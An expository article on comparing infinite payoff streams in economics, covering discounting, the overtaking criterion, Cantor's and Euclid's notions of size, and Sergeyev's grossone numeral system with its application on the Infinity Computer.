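# Grossone and the comparison of infinite payoffs

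## Why endless payoffs are hard to compare

A payoff stream is an endless sequence of payoffs, one for each period. Economists use such streams to judge policies whose effects continue indefinitely, such as how much a country should save. Each payoff then usually stands for the well-being of one generation. The stream (2, 2, 2, ...) is better than (1, 1, 1, ...) in every period, but the ordinary total of each is infinite, so the two streams are equal when judged by their totals.

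The problem can arise even if the future is finite. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) notes that it affects anyone who is less than fully certain that the future is finite. Even someone who is certain can face it, because the expected length of the future can still be infinite if the risk of everything ending falls over time.

### Partial sums and the symbol ∞

A partial sum is the total of a stream's payoffs up to a given finite period. For the stream (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...), the partial sums are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. They approach 1, and mathematicians define the endless sum as that limit. The partial sums of (1, 1, 1, ...) are 1, 2, 3, ..., and those of (2, 2, 2, ...) are 2, 4, 6, .... Neither sequence approaches a finite limit, and each eventually exceeds every finite number. Such a sum diverges, and its total is usually written as ∞.

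Endless payoffs are hard to compare using ∞ because ∞ + 1 = ∞ and ∞ + ∞ = ∞. Adding 100 to the first payoff of (1, 1, 1, ...) leaves the total at ∞, and so does doubling every payoff. Subtracting the totals does not help either. The mathematician Vieri Benci observes in *Numbers and numerosities* (2025) that the equation x + ∞ = ∞ has infinitely many solutions, so ∞ − ∞ could be any finite number. The doubled stream is exactly 1,000 ahead of the original after a thousand periods and a million ahead after a million periods, but writing ∞ for both totals loses this difference.

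In *Some paradoxes of Infinity revisited*, the mathematician Yaroslav Sergeyev (2023) compares arithmetic with ∞ to the counting words of the Pirahã, an Amazonian people who, by the account he relies on, count "one, two, many". For them 2 + 1 and 2 + 2 are both "many", and "many" plus one is "many". These answers are correct but imprecise, like saying that a garden with 547 trees has many trees. Sergeyev concludes that ∞ + 1 = ∞ results from a poor notation, not from the nature of infinity. But the comparison assumes that ∞ covers different numbers, as "many" covers 3 and 4. Everybody agrees that 3 and 4 are different, whereas someone who wants different infinite numbers has to say what they are and what rules they obey.

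### Discounting

The usual solution is to discount, giving each period a little less weight than the one before. With a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, the total of a stream (u₁, u₂, u₃, ...) becomes u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + .... At δ = 0.99, the stream (1, 1, 1, ...) totals 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and (2, 2, 2, ...) totals 200, twice as much, as expected. This works for any stream whose payoffs stay below some fixed ceiling, but it can fail for streams that grow. For example, the payoffs 1, 2, 4, 8, ... discounted at 0.99 become 1, 1.98, 3.92, ..., and their sum still diverges.

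Discounting gives up equal treatment of earlier and later people. Nakamura (2025), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, repeats a standard calculation: at 1 per cent a period, the well-being of people 100 periods from now counts for only about 37 per cent of its actual value. A policy that gives 1 unit to people today then ranks above one that gives 2 units to people 100 periods later, because 2 × 0.37 is only 0.74. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called the practice "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weakness of the imagination. Many economists since have agreed with him but discounted anyway, as Cai and Nitta document in *Treating the Future Equally*.

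Discounting a period's payoff is easier to defend when there is a real chance that nobody will be alive then, and Cai and Nitta quote the economist Nicholas Stern allowing for this. The contested kind of discounting gives people less weight merely for living later. Ord also objects that the weights apply to finite futures, which seems to me the more damaging complaint. An economist who discounts to make an infinite sum finite can also change the ranking of policies that end after fifty years, whose sums were already finite.

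### Comparing without discounting

Ramsey avoided discounting by assuming a highest obtainable rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and adding up the amounts by which enjoyment falls short of it. Suppose Bliss is 2. Then (0, 1, 2, 2, 2, ...) falls short by 2 + 1 = 3 and (1, 1, 2, 2, 2, ...) by 1 + 1 = 2, so the second is better. But the total shortfall is finite only for streams that reach Bliss or approach it quickly enough. Both (1, 1, 1, ...) and (0, 0, 0, ...) have an infinite shortfall, so this method leaves them tied.

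Nakamura prefers the long-run average, the number that the average payoff over the first T periods approaches as T grows. It is 1 for (1, 1, 1, ...) and 2 for (2, 2, 2, ...). Some streams have no such average, and when one exists, changing finitely many payoffs does not affect it.

The overtaking criterion compares partial sums instead of totals or averages. One stream is better than another if its partial sums stay larger from some period on. For example, the partial sums of (0, 0, 4, 1, 1, 1, ...) are 0, 0, 4, 5, 6, 7, ..., and those of (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, ...) are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, .... The first stream trails for two periods and is exactly 1 ahead from the third period on, so it is better by this criterion. Atsumi published a version of the criterion in 1965, as did von Weizsäcker (1965) in *Existence of Optimal Programs of Accumulation for an Infinite Time Horizon*.

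Some pairs of payoff streams have no winner under this rule. The partial sums of (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) are 1, 1, 2, 2, ..., and those of (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) are 0, 1, 1, 2, .... The first stream is ahead in every odd period and tied in every even one, so its lead never lasts. The rule also only ranks streams, without assigning a number to how good each one is.

### Two requirements on any ranking

Economists test rules like these against general requirements, two of which matter throughout this subject. Strong Pareto requires that a stream at least as good in every period, and better in one, is better overall. So (2, 1, 1, 1, ...) must be better than (1, 1, 1, 1, ...), although they differ in only one payoff. Finite Anonymity requires that swapping the payoffs of finitely many periods does not change a stream's value. So (5, 0, 1, 1, 1, ...) and (0, 5, 1, 1, 1, ...) must be equally good, because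 it cannot matter which of two generations gets the 5. The economist Peter Diamond introduced this idea in 1965, according to *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020).

The four rules fare as follows on three pairs of streams.

| Pair | Ordinary total | Discounted total (δ = 0.99) | Long-run average | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, ...) and (1, 1, 1, ...) | tie | first better | first better | first better |
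| (2, 1, 1, ...) and (1, 1, 1, ...) | tie | first better | tie | first better |
| (5, 0, 1, 1, ...) and (0, 5, 1, 1, ...) | tie | first better | tie | neither better |

Only overtaking gives the required answer in every row. Discounting gives the wrong answer in the last row, where the totals differ by 0.05 only because the 5 arrives one period later.

The word "finite" in Finite Anonymity is essential. Raising the second payoff in (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) from 0 to 1 gives (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), which is better by Strong Pareto. But each stream contains infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so rearranging infinitely many payoffs also turns the old stream into the new one. A rule that ignored every such rearrangement would have to rank the two streams as equal.

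Some economists keep the rule on rearrangements and weaken Pareto. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, require a stream to rank strictly higher only when it is no worse in any period and better in all but finitely many. They show that real numbers can be assigned to streams in a way that meets both conditions if and only if every non-empty set of allowed payoffs has a lowest or a highest member. The payoffs 1, 2, 3, ... satisfy this, but the fractions strictly between 0 and 1 do not. For the payoffs 1, 2, 3, ..., their function ranks the stream with fewer periods at the lowest payoff higher, and looks at the next payoff only to break ties. It therefore ranks (2, 2, 2, ...) above (1, 100, 100, 100, ...), even though the second stream is far better in every period but the first. Tjalling Koopmans described the underlying difficulty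 in 1960, writing that "there is not enough room in the set of real numbers" (quoted by Cai and Nitta).

### Chances of an infinite prize

The same tie appears when payoffs depend on chance. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A coin toss that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. If the prize is instead the whole stream (1, 1, 1, ...), with its ordinary total of ∞, the coin toss is worth ½ × ∞ + ½ × 0, which is also ∞. A one-in-a-million chance of winning the stream is worth ∞ too, so ordinary expected value gives no reason to prefer getting the stream for certain.

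A game can have an infinite expected value even if every prize is finite. In the St. Petersburg game, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ units if that takes n flips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives the expected value as ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which has the same terms as the first stream. Doubling every prize turns the sum into 2 + 2 + 2 + ..., but ordinary arithmetic gives the doubled game the same infinite expected value as the original.

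The overtaking criterion, which compares partial sums, helps in some cases. A coin toss for (1, 1, 1, ...) has the expected payoffs (½, ½, ½, ...), which the certain stream overtakes in the first period. But this works only if the prize arrives in instalments. A prize that comes all at once has no partial sums to compare, and since ½ × ∞ is still ∞, a coin toss for it has the same expected value as the certain prize.

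### Two ideas of size

The total of (1, 1, 1, ...) is the number of periods, so its size depends on what it means to count the members of an infinite set.

One idea is that two sets have the same number of members if we can match their members one to one with nothing left over. Benci calls this Hume's principle. Georg Cantor built his theory of infinite sets on it in the nineteenth century, and a set's size in this sense is called its cardinality. Doubling matches the natural numbers 1, 2, 3, ... with the even numbers 2, 4, 6, ..., so the two sets have the same cardinality, ℵ₀ (aleph-zero). Galileo noticed in 1638 that the natural numbers also match one to one with the squares, although most numbers are not squares. Some infinite sets have different cardinalities, but adding one member to an infinite set never changes its cardinality, so ℵ₀ + 1 = ℵ₀.

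The other idea is Euclid's principle that the whole is greater than the part. It implies that there are fewer even numbers than natural numbers, because the even numbers are only a part of the natural numbers. The two ideas always agree for finite sets, but they cannot both hold for infinite sets, because doubling pairs each natural number with a different even number and leaves none out. Cantor kept matching and gave up Euclid's principle. Benci's theory of numerosities, a rival way of measuring infinite sets, keeps Euclid's principle instead, so pairing off two sets no longer proves them equal in size. It gains a workable subtraction: if a is no larger than b, then a + x = b has exactly one solution.

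The stream (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) pays out in as many periods as (1, 1, 1, ...) if the periods are matched one to one, but in fewer by Euclid's principle. The Euclidean result fits Strong Pareto. Ord regards the two ideas as complementary, each suited to different purposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity* (2021), philosophers still debate whether infinite numbers must follow Cantor's criterion.

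### Hyperreal numbers

Mathematicians already have numbers with the properties that comparing the streams seems to require. The hyperreal numbers, which Abraham Robinson developed in the 1960s, extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitesimal members, and each of them comes from a sequence of reals. The constant sequence (5, 5, 5, ...) stands for 5. The sequence (1, 2, 3, ...) stands for an infinite number, ω, because it exceeds any constant sequence from some position on, and (2, 3, 4, ...) stands for ω + 1. Arithmetic is done position by position. Sequences such as (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) are harder to interpret and require an ultrafilter, a rule that decides which sets of positions count. Of any set and its complement, exactly one counts; a set that lacks only finitely many positions always counts; any set containing one that counts also counts; and so does the overlap of two that count.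 If the odd positions count, (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) stands for 0, and otherwise for 1. Nobody can write such a rule out in full, because its existence rests on the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain objects exist without constructing them. The transfer principle guarantees that every first-order statement true of the real numbers (roughly, one about individual numbers and not about sets of them) is also true of the hyperreal numbers.

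Sergeyev took a different approach in 2003 by postulating an infinite number, grossone, written ①, as the number of elements in the set of natural numbers. In *Independence of the grossone-based infinity methodology from non-standard analysis* (2018), he applies the principle that the part is less than the whole to grossone as well as to finite numbers.

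## What grossone is and how it counts infinite sets

Sergeyev's theory has three postulates about mathematics in general and one axiom about grossone. All four depend on a distinction between numbers and the symbols that stand for them.

### Numbers and numerals

A numeral is a symbol, or a group of symbols, that represents a number. "10", "ten" and "X" are different numerals for the same number. Some numeral systems can express numbers that others cannot. Roman numerals cannot express zero or negative numbers, so the answer to X − X cannot be written in them. Decimal numerals can express far more numbers, but some are too long to write out in practice. Sergeyev (2017), in *Numerical infinities and infinitesimals*, calculates that writing a numeral with 10¹⁰⁰ digits, at one digit per nanosecond, would take about 3.2 × 10⁸³ years.

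Sergeyev's main example is the Pirahã, who have no numerals for 3 and 4. Those are still different numbers, and he thinks the same is true of the infinite numbers that ∞ and ℵ₀ do not distinguish. He compares a numeral system to the lens of a microscope. A physicist who sees two black dots through a weak lens may see ten smaller ones through a stronger lens. Both observations are correct, at different levels of accuracy, but neither establishes what the object is.

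Sergeyev also holds that "the set of all finite numbers" refers to a definite set only once someone has chosen a numeral system. In *Methodology of Numerical Computations with Infinities and Infinitesimals* (2010), he says the phrase means {1, 2} for the Pirahã and {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} for the Mundurukú, another Amazonian people, who calculate exactly only with numbers up to 5. This is hard to reconcile with his main example, which works only if 3 and 4 exist whether or not anyone can name them.

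### The three postulates

Postulate 1 is that infinite and infinitesimal objects exist but that people and machines can carry out only finitely many operations. So nobody can count an infinite set member by member, and every usable numeral must have finitely many symbols.

Postulate 2 begins, "We shall not tell what are the mathematical objects we deal with". On this view, mathematicians can only build better tools for describing those objects. Sergeyev writes that he would rather make a hammer and use it than describe what a hammer is. Axioms are then rules for working with numerals, and they can be revised when better numerals are developed.

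Postulate 3 applies Euclid's principle, "The part is less than the whole", to all numbers, sets and processes, finite or infinite. Sergeyev gives the example of somebody who walks one metre towards an object infinitely far away. In arithmetic with ∞, the remaining distance is unchanged, because ∞ − 1 = ∞. Under Postulate 3, it is one metre shorter.

Sergeyev relies mostly on Postulate 3 to calculate the sizes of sets. He uses the other two postulates mainly to decide which questions have an answer.

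### The Infinite Unit Axiom

Sergeyev leads up to the axiom with a story about a granary that holds too many seeds to count. Workers fill identical sacks with seeds, load the sacks onto identical trucks and the trucks into identical train wagons. In Sergeyev's 2023 version they report 34 wagons, 27 trucks, 16 sacks and 134 seeds. Nobody knows how many seeds a sack holds, but the number is fixed, so taking away one seed changes the report from 134 seeds to 133. Grossone works like the sack. It is a unit of fixed size, and the seeds in it are the natural numbers 1, 2, 3, .... (Sergeyev leaves out zero.)

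The Infinite Unit Axiom introduces ① as the number of elements of the set of natural numbers, ℕ, and gives it three properties.

Infinity: n < ① for every finite natural number n. Grossone is larger than any finite number.

Under the Identity property, grossone (①) combines with 0 and 1 in the same way as a positive finite number: 0 · ① = ① · 0 = 0, ① − ① = 0, ①/① = 1, ①⁰ = 1, 1^① = 1 and 0^① = 0.

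Divisibility means that, for every finite natural number n, each of the n sets ℕₖ,ₙ = {k, k + n, k + 2n, k + 3n, ...}, with k running from 1 to n, has ①/n elements. These sets split the natural numbers into n classes, each one nth the size of the whole.

Sergeyev adds the axiom to the usual laws of arithmetic for real numbers, so he can add, multiply and rearrange terms with ① as with any other number. If ① + 1 were equal to ①, subtracting ① from both sides would give 1 = 0, so the two must differ. The same argument doesn't work for ∞ + 1 = ∞, because ∞ − ∞ is undefined.

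The three properties differ in importance. Sergeyev remarks that he could leave out Identity, since it follows once ① is a number like any other. Many numbers satisfy Infinity, because if ① is larger than every finite number, so are ① + 1 and ①/2. Divisibility connects ① to particular sets.

### Half of the natural numbers

With n = 1, Divisibility covers the whole set ℕ, which has ①/1 = ① elements. With n = 2 there are two classes, the odd numbers {1, 3, 5, ...} and the even numbers {2, 4, 6, ...}, each with ①/2 elements. With n = 3 the classes are {1, 4, 7, ...}, {2, 5, 8, ...} and {3, 6, 9, ...}, each with ①/3 elements. For every n, the n classes of ①/n elements have ① elements in total.

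Sergeyev insists that the odd and even numbers are equally numerous because of the axiom, not because we can match them one to one. He can't rely on one-to-one matching because it would also make the even numbers as numerous as all the natural numbers, which Postulate 3 rules out.

But Postulate 3 alone does not give ①/2 either. It implies only that there are fewer even numbers than natural numbers. The numbers from 1 to 8 include four odd and four even numbers, while those from 1 to 7 include four odd and only three even. An infinite collection could in principle resemble either case. The theory of numerosities, which also keeps Euclid's principle, writes α for the size of ℕ and usually gives the even numbers the size α/2, but *On the limits of comparing subset sizes within N* (2024) notes that α/2 − 1 is also admissible. Sergeyev sets the size at ①/2 by postulate.

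Divisibility therefore makes ① an even number, a multiple of 3, and a multiple of every other finite number. No positive finite number is like this, since none is a multiple of the number after it. Factorials come close, as 10! = 1 × 2 × ... × 10 is a multiple of every number up to 10. *A Trivial Formalization of the Theory of Grossone* (Gutman and Kutateladze, 2008) models ① as the factorial of an infinitely large number, which makes every ①/n a whole number. Sergeyev's own reason that ①/n must be whole is that it counts the members of a set.

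### Integers, pairs and squares

Once these sizes are fixed, ordinary counting gives many others. If we remove 3, 5, 10, 23 and 114 from the natural numbers, ① − 5 are left. In a harder example, Sergeyev intersects {4, 9, 14, ...}, which goes up in steps of 5, with {3, 14, 25, ...}, which goes up in steps of 11. The numbers in both are 14, 69, 124 and so on, in steps of 55, so there are ①/55 of them. He then adds 3, 4, 5 and 69, which makes ①/55 + 3 members because 69 is already there.

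The integers consist of ① positive numbers, ① negative numbers and zero, which makes 2① + 1. Ord gets a result of the same form with the hyperreal numbers by counting the integers from −1 to 1, −2 to 2, −3 to 3 and so on. The counts form the sequence 3, 5, 7, ..., which represents 2ω + 1.

There are ① × ① = ①² pairs of natural numbers, such as (3, 8), because there are ① choices for the first number and ① for the second. Fractions can be counted the same way. A fraction p/q has 2① + 1 possible numerators and 2① possible denominators, since q cannot be 0, so there are (2① + 1) × 2① = 4①² + 2① fractions. This is the number of numerals, not of rational numbers, so 1/2 and 2/4 count separately, and zero appears 2① times, once for each denominator.

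The squares 1, 4, 9, 16, ... are not evenly spaced, so Divisibility does not apply to them directly. Sergeyev instead counts the numbers i whose square is no larger than ①. If i² ≤ ①, then i ≤ √①, so there are ⌊√①⌋ squares, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The rounding is necessary because the axiom does not determine whether ① is a square. There are infinitely many squares, but infinitely many times more even numbers, because ①/2 divided by √① is √①/2, which is infinite.

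The same method confirms the sizes that Divisibility gives. The set {k, k + n, k + 2n, ...} has ⌊(① − k)/n⌋ + 1 members no larger than ①. Since ①/n is whole and k lies between 1 and n, the floor is ①/n − 1, so the count is ①/n.

All the sets below have the cardinality ℵ₀ in Cantor's theory. The middle column gives their sizes if we stop counting at 100.

| Set | Size if numbers stop at 100 | Size with grossone |
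|---|---|---|
| Natural numbers | 100 | ① |
| Natural numbers without the number 1 | 99 | ① − 1 |
| Even numbers | 50 | ①/2 |
| Integers, positive and negative | 201 | 2① + 1 |
| Pairs of natural numbers | 10,000 | ①² |
| Squares | 10 | ⌊√①⌋ |

Each size in the last column is calculated with the same formula as the size beside it, with ① in place of 100. The counting is easy because Sergeyev treats the natural numbers as if they had a last element.

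### The last natural number

Sergeyev does hold that they come to an end. In the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, the number 5 is both the number of elements and the largest element. He extends this to the natural numbers, so that ① is itself a natural number, and the last one:

ℕ = {1, 2, 3, ..., ①/2 − 1, ①/2, ①/2 + 1, ..., ① − 2, ① − 1, ①}

He regards this as the same set that mathematicians usually write as {1, 2, 3, ...}, described with a more powerful numeral system. The elements people can express depend on their numerals for finite numbers. If the Pirahã added ① to their numerals for 1 and 2, they could express exactly ten natural numbers: 1, 2, ①/2 − 2, ①/2 − 1, ①/2, ①/2 + 1, ①/2 + 2, ① − 2, ① − 1 and ①.

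Sergeyev argues that ℕ must have infinite members. If we start from 1 and keep adding 1, every number we reach is finite, and every set {1, 2, ..., n} has finitely many elements. He says that if ℕ had only finite members, it would also be finite, contradicting the assumption that it is infinite. The usual answer is that ℕ includes all the sets {1, 2, ..., n} but is not one of them. Because there is no largest such set, ℕ can be infinite although each of its members is finite. Gutman and Kutateladze reject Sergeyev's version of ℕ because the natural numbers, as usually understood, have no greatest element.

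By Postulate 3, ① + 1 is larger than ①, so if ① is the last natural number, ① + 1 lies outside ℕ. Sergeyev therefore states as a theorem that adding two natural numbers does not always give a natural number. He calls the longer series 1, 2, ..., ①, ① + 1, ..., ①², ... the extended natural numbers. They include the sizes of sets larger than ℕ, such as the set of integers, which has 2① + 1 elements. But he has no numeral for how many extended natural numbers there are, and suggests that expressing it may require further symbols, such as ②.

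Doubling ordinarily pairs each natural number with an even natural number. In Sergeyev's system, doubling the numbers from 1 to ①/2 already produces every even natural number, because twice ①/2 is ①. Doubling any larger number in ℕ gives a result outside ℕ. For example, ①/2 + 1 becomes ① + 2, and ① becomes 2①. The doubled set {2, 4, ..., 2①} has ① members, as many as ℕ, but half of them lie outside ℕ.

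Sergeyev describes one-to-one matching as an instrument too inaccurate to show that there are fewer even numbers than natural numbers. This is an odd charge, because matching is exact for finite sets, and his own treatment of doubling matches numbers just as exactly. The difference is that in his system, doubling sends half of the natural numbers outside ℕ. He can therefore keep both Euclid's principle and exact matching, but he has to give up the rule that twice a natural number is a natural number.

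### Sequences have at most ① terms

Mathematicians define an infinite sequence as a rule that assigns a term to each natural number. Since there are ① natural numbers, Sergeyev concludes that no sequence has more than ① terms, and he calls a sequence complete if it has exactly ①. Removing terms from a sequence makes it shorter.

Defining a sequence then requires its number of terms as well as a formula. The sequence 5, 10, 15, ... could have ① terms and end at 5①, or it could have 2①/5 terms and end at 2①, and these are different sequences. Two sequences also can't always be joined end to end. A sequence of 2①/5 terms followed by one of 4①/5 terms would have 6①/5 terms, which is more than the maximum of ①. The first ① terms form a complete sequence, and the remaining ①/5 have to start another.

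The limit applies to anything that happens step by step, including a payoff stream with one payoff in each period. Sergeyev exempts sums, because people don't have to add numbers one after another. He therefore allows sums with 2① terms.

Sergeyev uses the limit to solve the puzzle of Thomson's lamp. The lamp is on for half a minute, off for a quarter, on for an eighth, and so on, and the puzzle is whether it is on or off after one minute. In standard mathematics the sequence of intervals has no last member, so the description of the switching doesn't settle the question. Sergeyev answers that there are at most ① intervals. The lamp is off in every even-numbered interval, and ① is even, so it is off in the last one. The intervals add up to 1 − 1/2^① minutes, which is infinitesimally less than one minute. The answer depends entirely on ① being even, which follows only from Divisibility.

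### Hilbert's hotel and the Gross Hotel

Postulate 3 and the last natural number both bear on a famous story by the mathematician David Hilbert. A hotel has infinitely many rooms, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and all of them are full. When a new guest arrives, the manager moves the guest in room 1 to room 2, the guest in room 2 to room 3, and so on. Every guest has a next room to go to, and room 1 is free for the newcomer. As *The True (?) Story of Hilbert's Infinite Hotel* (2014) recounts, the hotel can even take infinitely many new guests without anyone leaving. For example, moving each guest from room n to room 2n frees all the odd-numbered rooms.

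Sergeyev objects that "infinitely many rooms" is too vague, and supposes that there are ①. When every guest moves up one room, the guest in room ① has to go to room ① + 1, which does not exist. Sergeyev concluded in 2010 that a full hotel cannot take a new guest and keep all the old ones, just like a full hotel with 50 rooms. In later papers he stresses that the traditional answer is still correct, because the newcomer does get room 1, but that it omits the guest who has to leave. The plan for infinitely many newcomers fails in the same way. The guest in room ①/2 can move to room ①, but the next guest would need room ① + 2.

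Gutman and Kutateladze answer with what they call the Gross Hotel. It also has ① rooms, all full. This time the manager moves only the guests in finite-numbered rooms, each from room n to room n + 1. The guests in infinite-numbered rooms, such as ①/2 and ①, stay where they are. If n is finite, then n + 1 is also finite and therefore less than ①, so room n + 1 exists. Its previous occupant has also moved up by one, so it is empty. This frees room 1 without anyone leaving the hotel.

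Sergeyev assumes that there is a last room, numbered ①, and that every collection of rooms is larger than any part of it. If so, no rearrangement can free room 1 for a new guest, because the ① existing guests would have to fit into rooms 2 to ①, and there are only ① − 1 of those. Gutman and Kutateladze assume that the manager can identify the guests in finite-numbered rooms, and that there is no last guest among them. These guests then form a copy of Hilbert's original hotel inside the larger one.

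The two sets of assumptions cannot both hold. The Gross Hotel move puts everyone from the finite-numbered rooms into those same rooms without room 1, so a part has as many places as the whole. To avoid this, Sergeyev could appeal to his view that "all finite numbers" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a numeral system. But any numeral system people can use expresses only finitely many finite numbers, so the manager's list would have a last guest, and the room after that guest's would be occupied.

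But the manager could do without a list by posting a notice in every room that says "If the number on your door is finite, move up by one." The notice uses "finite" exactly as Infinity does when it makes ① larger than every finite number, so it is hard to reject the notice and keep the axiom. If we accept the notice, a hotel with ① rooms can still count as full only if the rule that the part is less than the whole does not apply to collections such as "the finite-numbered rooms". But Postulate 3 applies the rule to all sets and processes.

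## Writing and computing with grossone numbers

The sizes 2① + 1 and ①² are both sums of powers of ①. Sergeyev uses such sums as a general notation for infinite numbers and designed a computer to calculate with them.

### The positional form

In decimal notation, 207 means 2 × 10² + 0 × 10 + 7. A grossone numeral, such as 2①² + ① − 3, uses ① instead of 10. It is a finite sum of powers of ①, each multiplied by a finite coefficient. Sergeyev calls the coefficients grossdigits and the exponents grosspowers. He lists the powers in decreasing order and often leaves out the plus signs, so 2① + 100 becomes 2①¹100①⁰.

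A grossdigit can be any finite number except zero, such as 100, −3 or 0.5. Decimal digits stop at 9 because ten units make one unit of the next size, but no finite number of units makes ①, so there is never anything to carry. Grosspowers need not be whole numbers either, as in one of Sergeyev's examples, 7.6①^244.5 + 34①³².

Powers of ① can also be negative. The numeral ①⁻¹ means 1/①, which is greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every finite n. Such a number is infinitesimal. In the granary story, one seed is ①⁻¹ of a sack.

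If all the exponents are finite, the highest one shows what kind of number a numeral stands for.

| Numeral | Highest grosspower | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| 2①² + ① − 3 | 2 | infinite |
| 0.001①^0.5 − 1,000,000 | 0.5 | infinite |
| 5 − 3①⁻¹ | 0 | finite, infinitesimally less than 5 |
| 4①⁻² | −2 | infinitesimal |

Some of Sergeyev's own numbers are not in this form. The set ℕ has 2^① subsets, but 2^① is a power of 2, not of ①. The number of squares in ℕ is ⌊√①⌋, which involves rounding.

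### Adding, multiplying and comparing

To add two numerals, we add the coefficients of equal powers of ① and copy the other terms. Sergeyev adds 16.5①^44.2 − 12①¹² + 17 and 6.23①³ + 10.1 + 15①^−4.1. Only the finite parts, 17 and 10.1, have the same power, so the sum is 16.5①^44.2 − 12①¹² + 6.23①³ + 27.1 + 15①^−4.1.

To multiply, we multiply every term of one numeral by every term of the other, adding the exponents:

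(2① + 3)(① − 1) = 2①² − 2① + 3① − 3 = 2①² + ① − 3

With 10 in place of ①, this becomes 23 × 9 = 207, which is correct.

To compare two numerals, we subtract one from the other and look at the sign of the result. *Independence of the grossone-based infinity methodology from non-standard analysis* compares 3①² with ① − 1. The difference is 3①² − ① + 1 = ①(3① − 1) + 1, which is positive, so 3①² is larger. When the exponents are finite, the difference always has the same sign as its leading coefficient. Even 0.001①² exceeds 1,000①, because their difference is ①(0.001① − 1,000), and ① is larger than a million.

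### Division and where to stop

Grossone numbers can be divided by long division, which sometimes ends with no remainder. Sergeyev divides −10①³ + 16 + 42①⁻³ by 5①³ + 7 and gets exactly −2 + 6①⁻³. If the 42 is changed to 40, the same steps leave a remainder of −2①⁻³, and the division continues.

The quotient 1/(① − 1) never ends. Dividing 1 by the leading term ① gives ①⁻¹. Multiplying back, ①⁻¹(① − 1) = 1 − ①⁻¹, which leaves a remainder of ①⁻¹. Dividing this by ① gives the next term, ①⁻², and leaves a remainder of ①⁻². The pattern repeats:

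1/(① − 1) = ①⁻¹ + ①⁻² + ①⁻³ + ...

The same thing happens in decimal notation, where 1/(10 − 1) = 1/9 = 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + .... No finite sum with finite exponents equals 1/(① − 1). If we multiply such a sum by ① − 1, the product has at least two terms, because nothing cancels the sum's highest term times ① or its lowest term times −1. The product therefore cannot be 1.

Sergeyev's rule is to stop when the result is accurate enough, but the accuracy needed depends on how the result is used later. He shows this with the equations x₂ = 2 and 2x₁ + 2x₂ = 2, whose solution is x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 2. Standard elimination would start by dividing by the coefficient of x₁ in the first equation, which is 0. People usually avoid this by swapping the equations, but Sergeyev replaces the 0 with ①⁻¹ and gets x₂ = 2 + 1/(① − 1) and x₁ = 2① − ①x₂. If we shorten x₂ to 2 + ①⁻¹, then x₁ = 2① − 2① − 1 = −1, which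 is correct. If we shorten it to 2, then x₁ = 0, which is wrong. Because the calculation multiplies x₂ by ①, dropping an infinitesimal too early can cause a finite error. By the same reasoning, dropping a finite part before multiplying by ① can cause an infinite error.

### The Infinity Computer

Sergeyev applied for an international patent on the Infinity Computer in 2004. The design has a memory for grossone numerals and an arithmetic unit that operates on them. According to Amodio, Brugnano and colleagues (2020), in *On the use of the Infinity Computer architecture*, he now holds patents in the European Union, the United States and Russia, and the final goal is a dedicated processor. Sergeyev and others have so far worked with a software simulator, and he has used the same technology to build a program called the Infinity Calculator.

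The computer stores the coefficient and the exponent of each term as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. If a program uses only the powers ①⁰, ①⁻¹, ①⁻² and so on, it can store just the coefficients in order. Multiplying a numeral of three terms by one of four takes 12 multiplications of coefficients. Because longer numerals take more work, programs cut them off at a chosen power.

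One use is calculating derivatives, the rates at which functions change. An ordinary program estimates a derivative by changing the input by a small step and measuring the change in output. If the step is too large, the estimate is inaccurate, and if it is too small, the two outputs are so close that rounding destroys the difference. Sergeyev uses a step of ①⁻¹. For the function f(x) = (x + 1)/(x − 1) at x = 3, his method gives

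f(3 + ①⁻¹) = 2 − 0.5①⁻¹ + 0.25①⁻² − 0.125①⁻³ + ...

The finite part is f(3) = 2, and the coefficient of ①⁻¹ is the first derivative, −0.5. Multiplying the next two coefficients by 2 and by 6 gives the second and third derivatives, 0.5 and −0.75. One evaluation gives the value and all three derivatives because the machine keeps each power of ① separate.

Engineers can also use the arithmetic in Simulink, a program for modelling systems as block diagrams. *Representation of grossone-based arithmetic in Simulink for scientific computing* (2020) describes the connection between the two, and Falcone, Garro and Mukhametzhanov, in *A Simulink-based software solution using the Infinity Computer methodology*, add a block that calculates higher derivatives. In *Advantages of the usage of the Infinity Computer*, Garro, Mukhametzhanov and Sergeyev (2022) test a method based on the Infinity Computer on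 models of water tanks and a thermostat. Such models can switch state infinitely often in a finite time, like Thomson's lamp, and this switching leads to inconsistent simulation results.

Amodio and colleagues use the same storage format for ordinary finite numbers. They cut a long binary number into blocks of eight digits and use these as the coefficients of ①⁰, ①⁻¹, ①⁻² and so on. In one example they calculate x + y − z, where z is almost equal to x + y. With one block per number, the computed answer is 0. With two blocks it is still off by more than a quarter, and with three it is accurate enough. The program adds blocks only when it detects a loss of accuracy. Because 2⁸ = 256 takes the place of ①, the program has to carry digits between blocks, but the arithmetic is otherwise the same as for an infinite ①.

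### Numerical or symbolic

Sergeyev says the Infinity Computer works numerically, whereas other systems with infinite numbers work only symbolically. He uses "numerical calculation" to mean calculation with floating-point numbers, which a computer rounds to fit its memory. Symbolic calculation means exact manipulation of expressions with variables that have no given value, such as x² − x.

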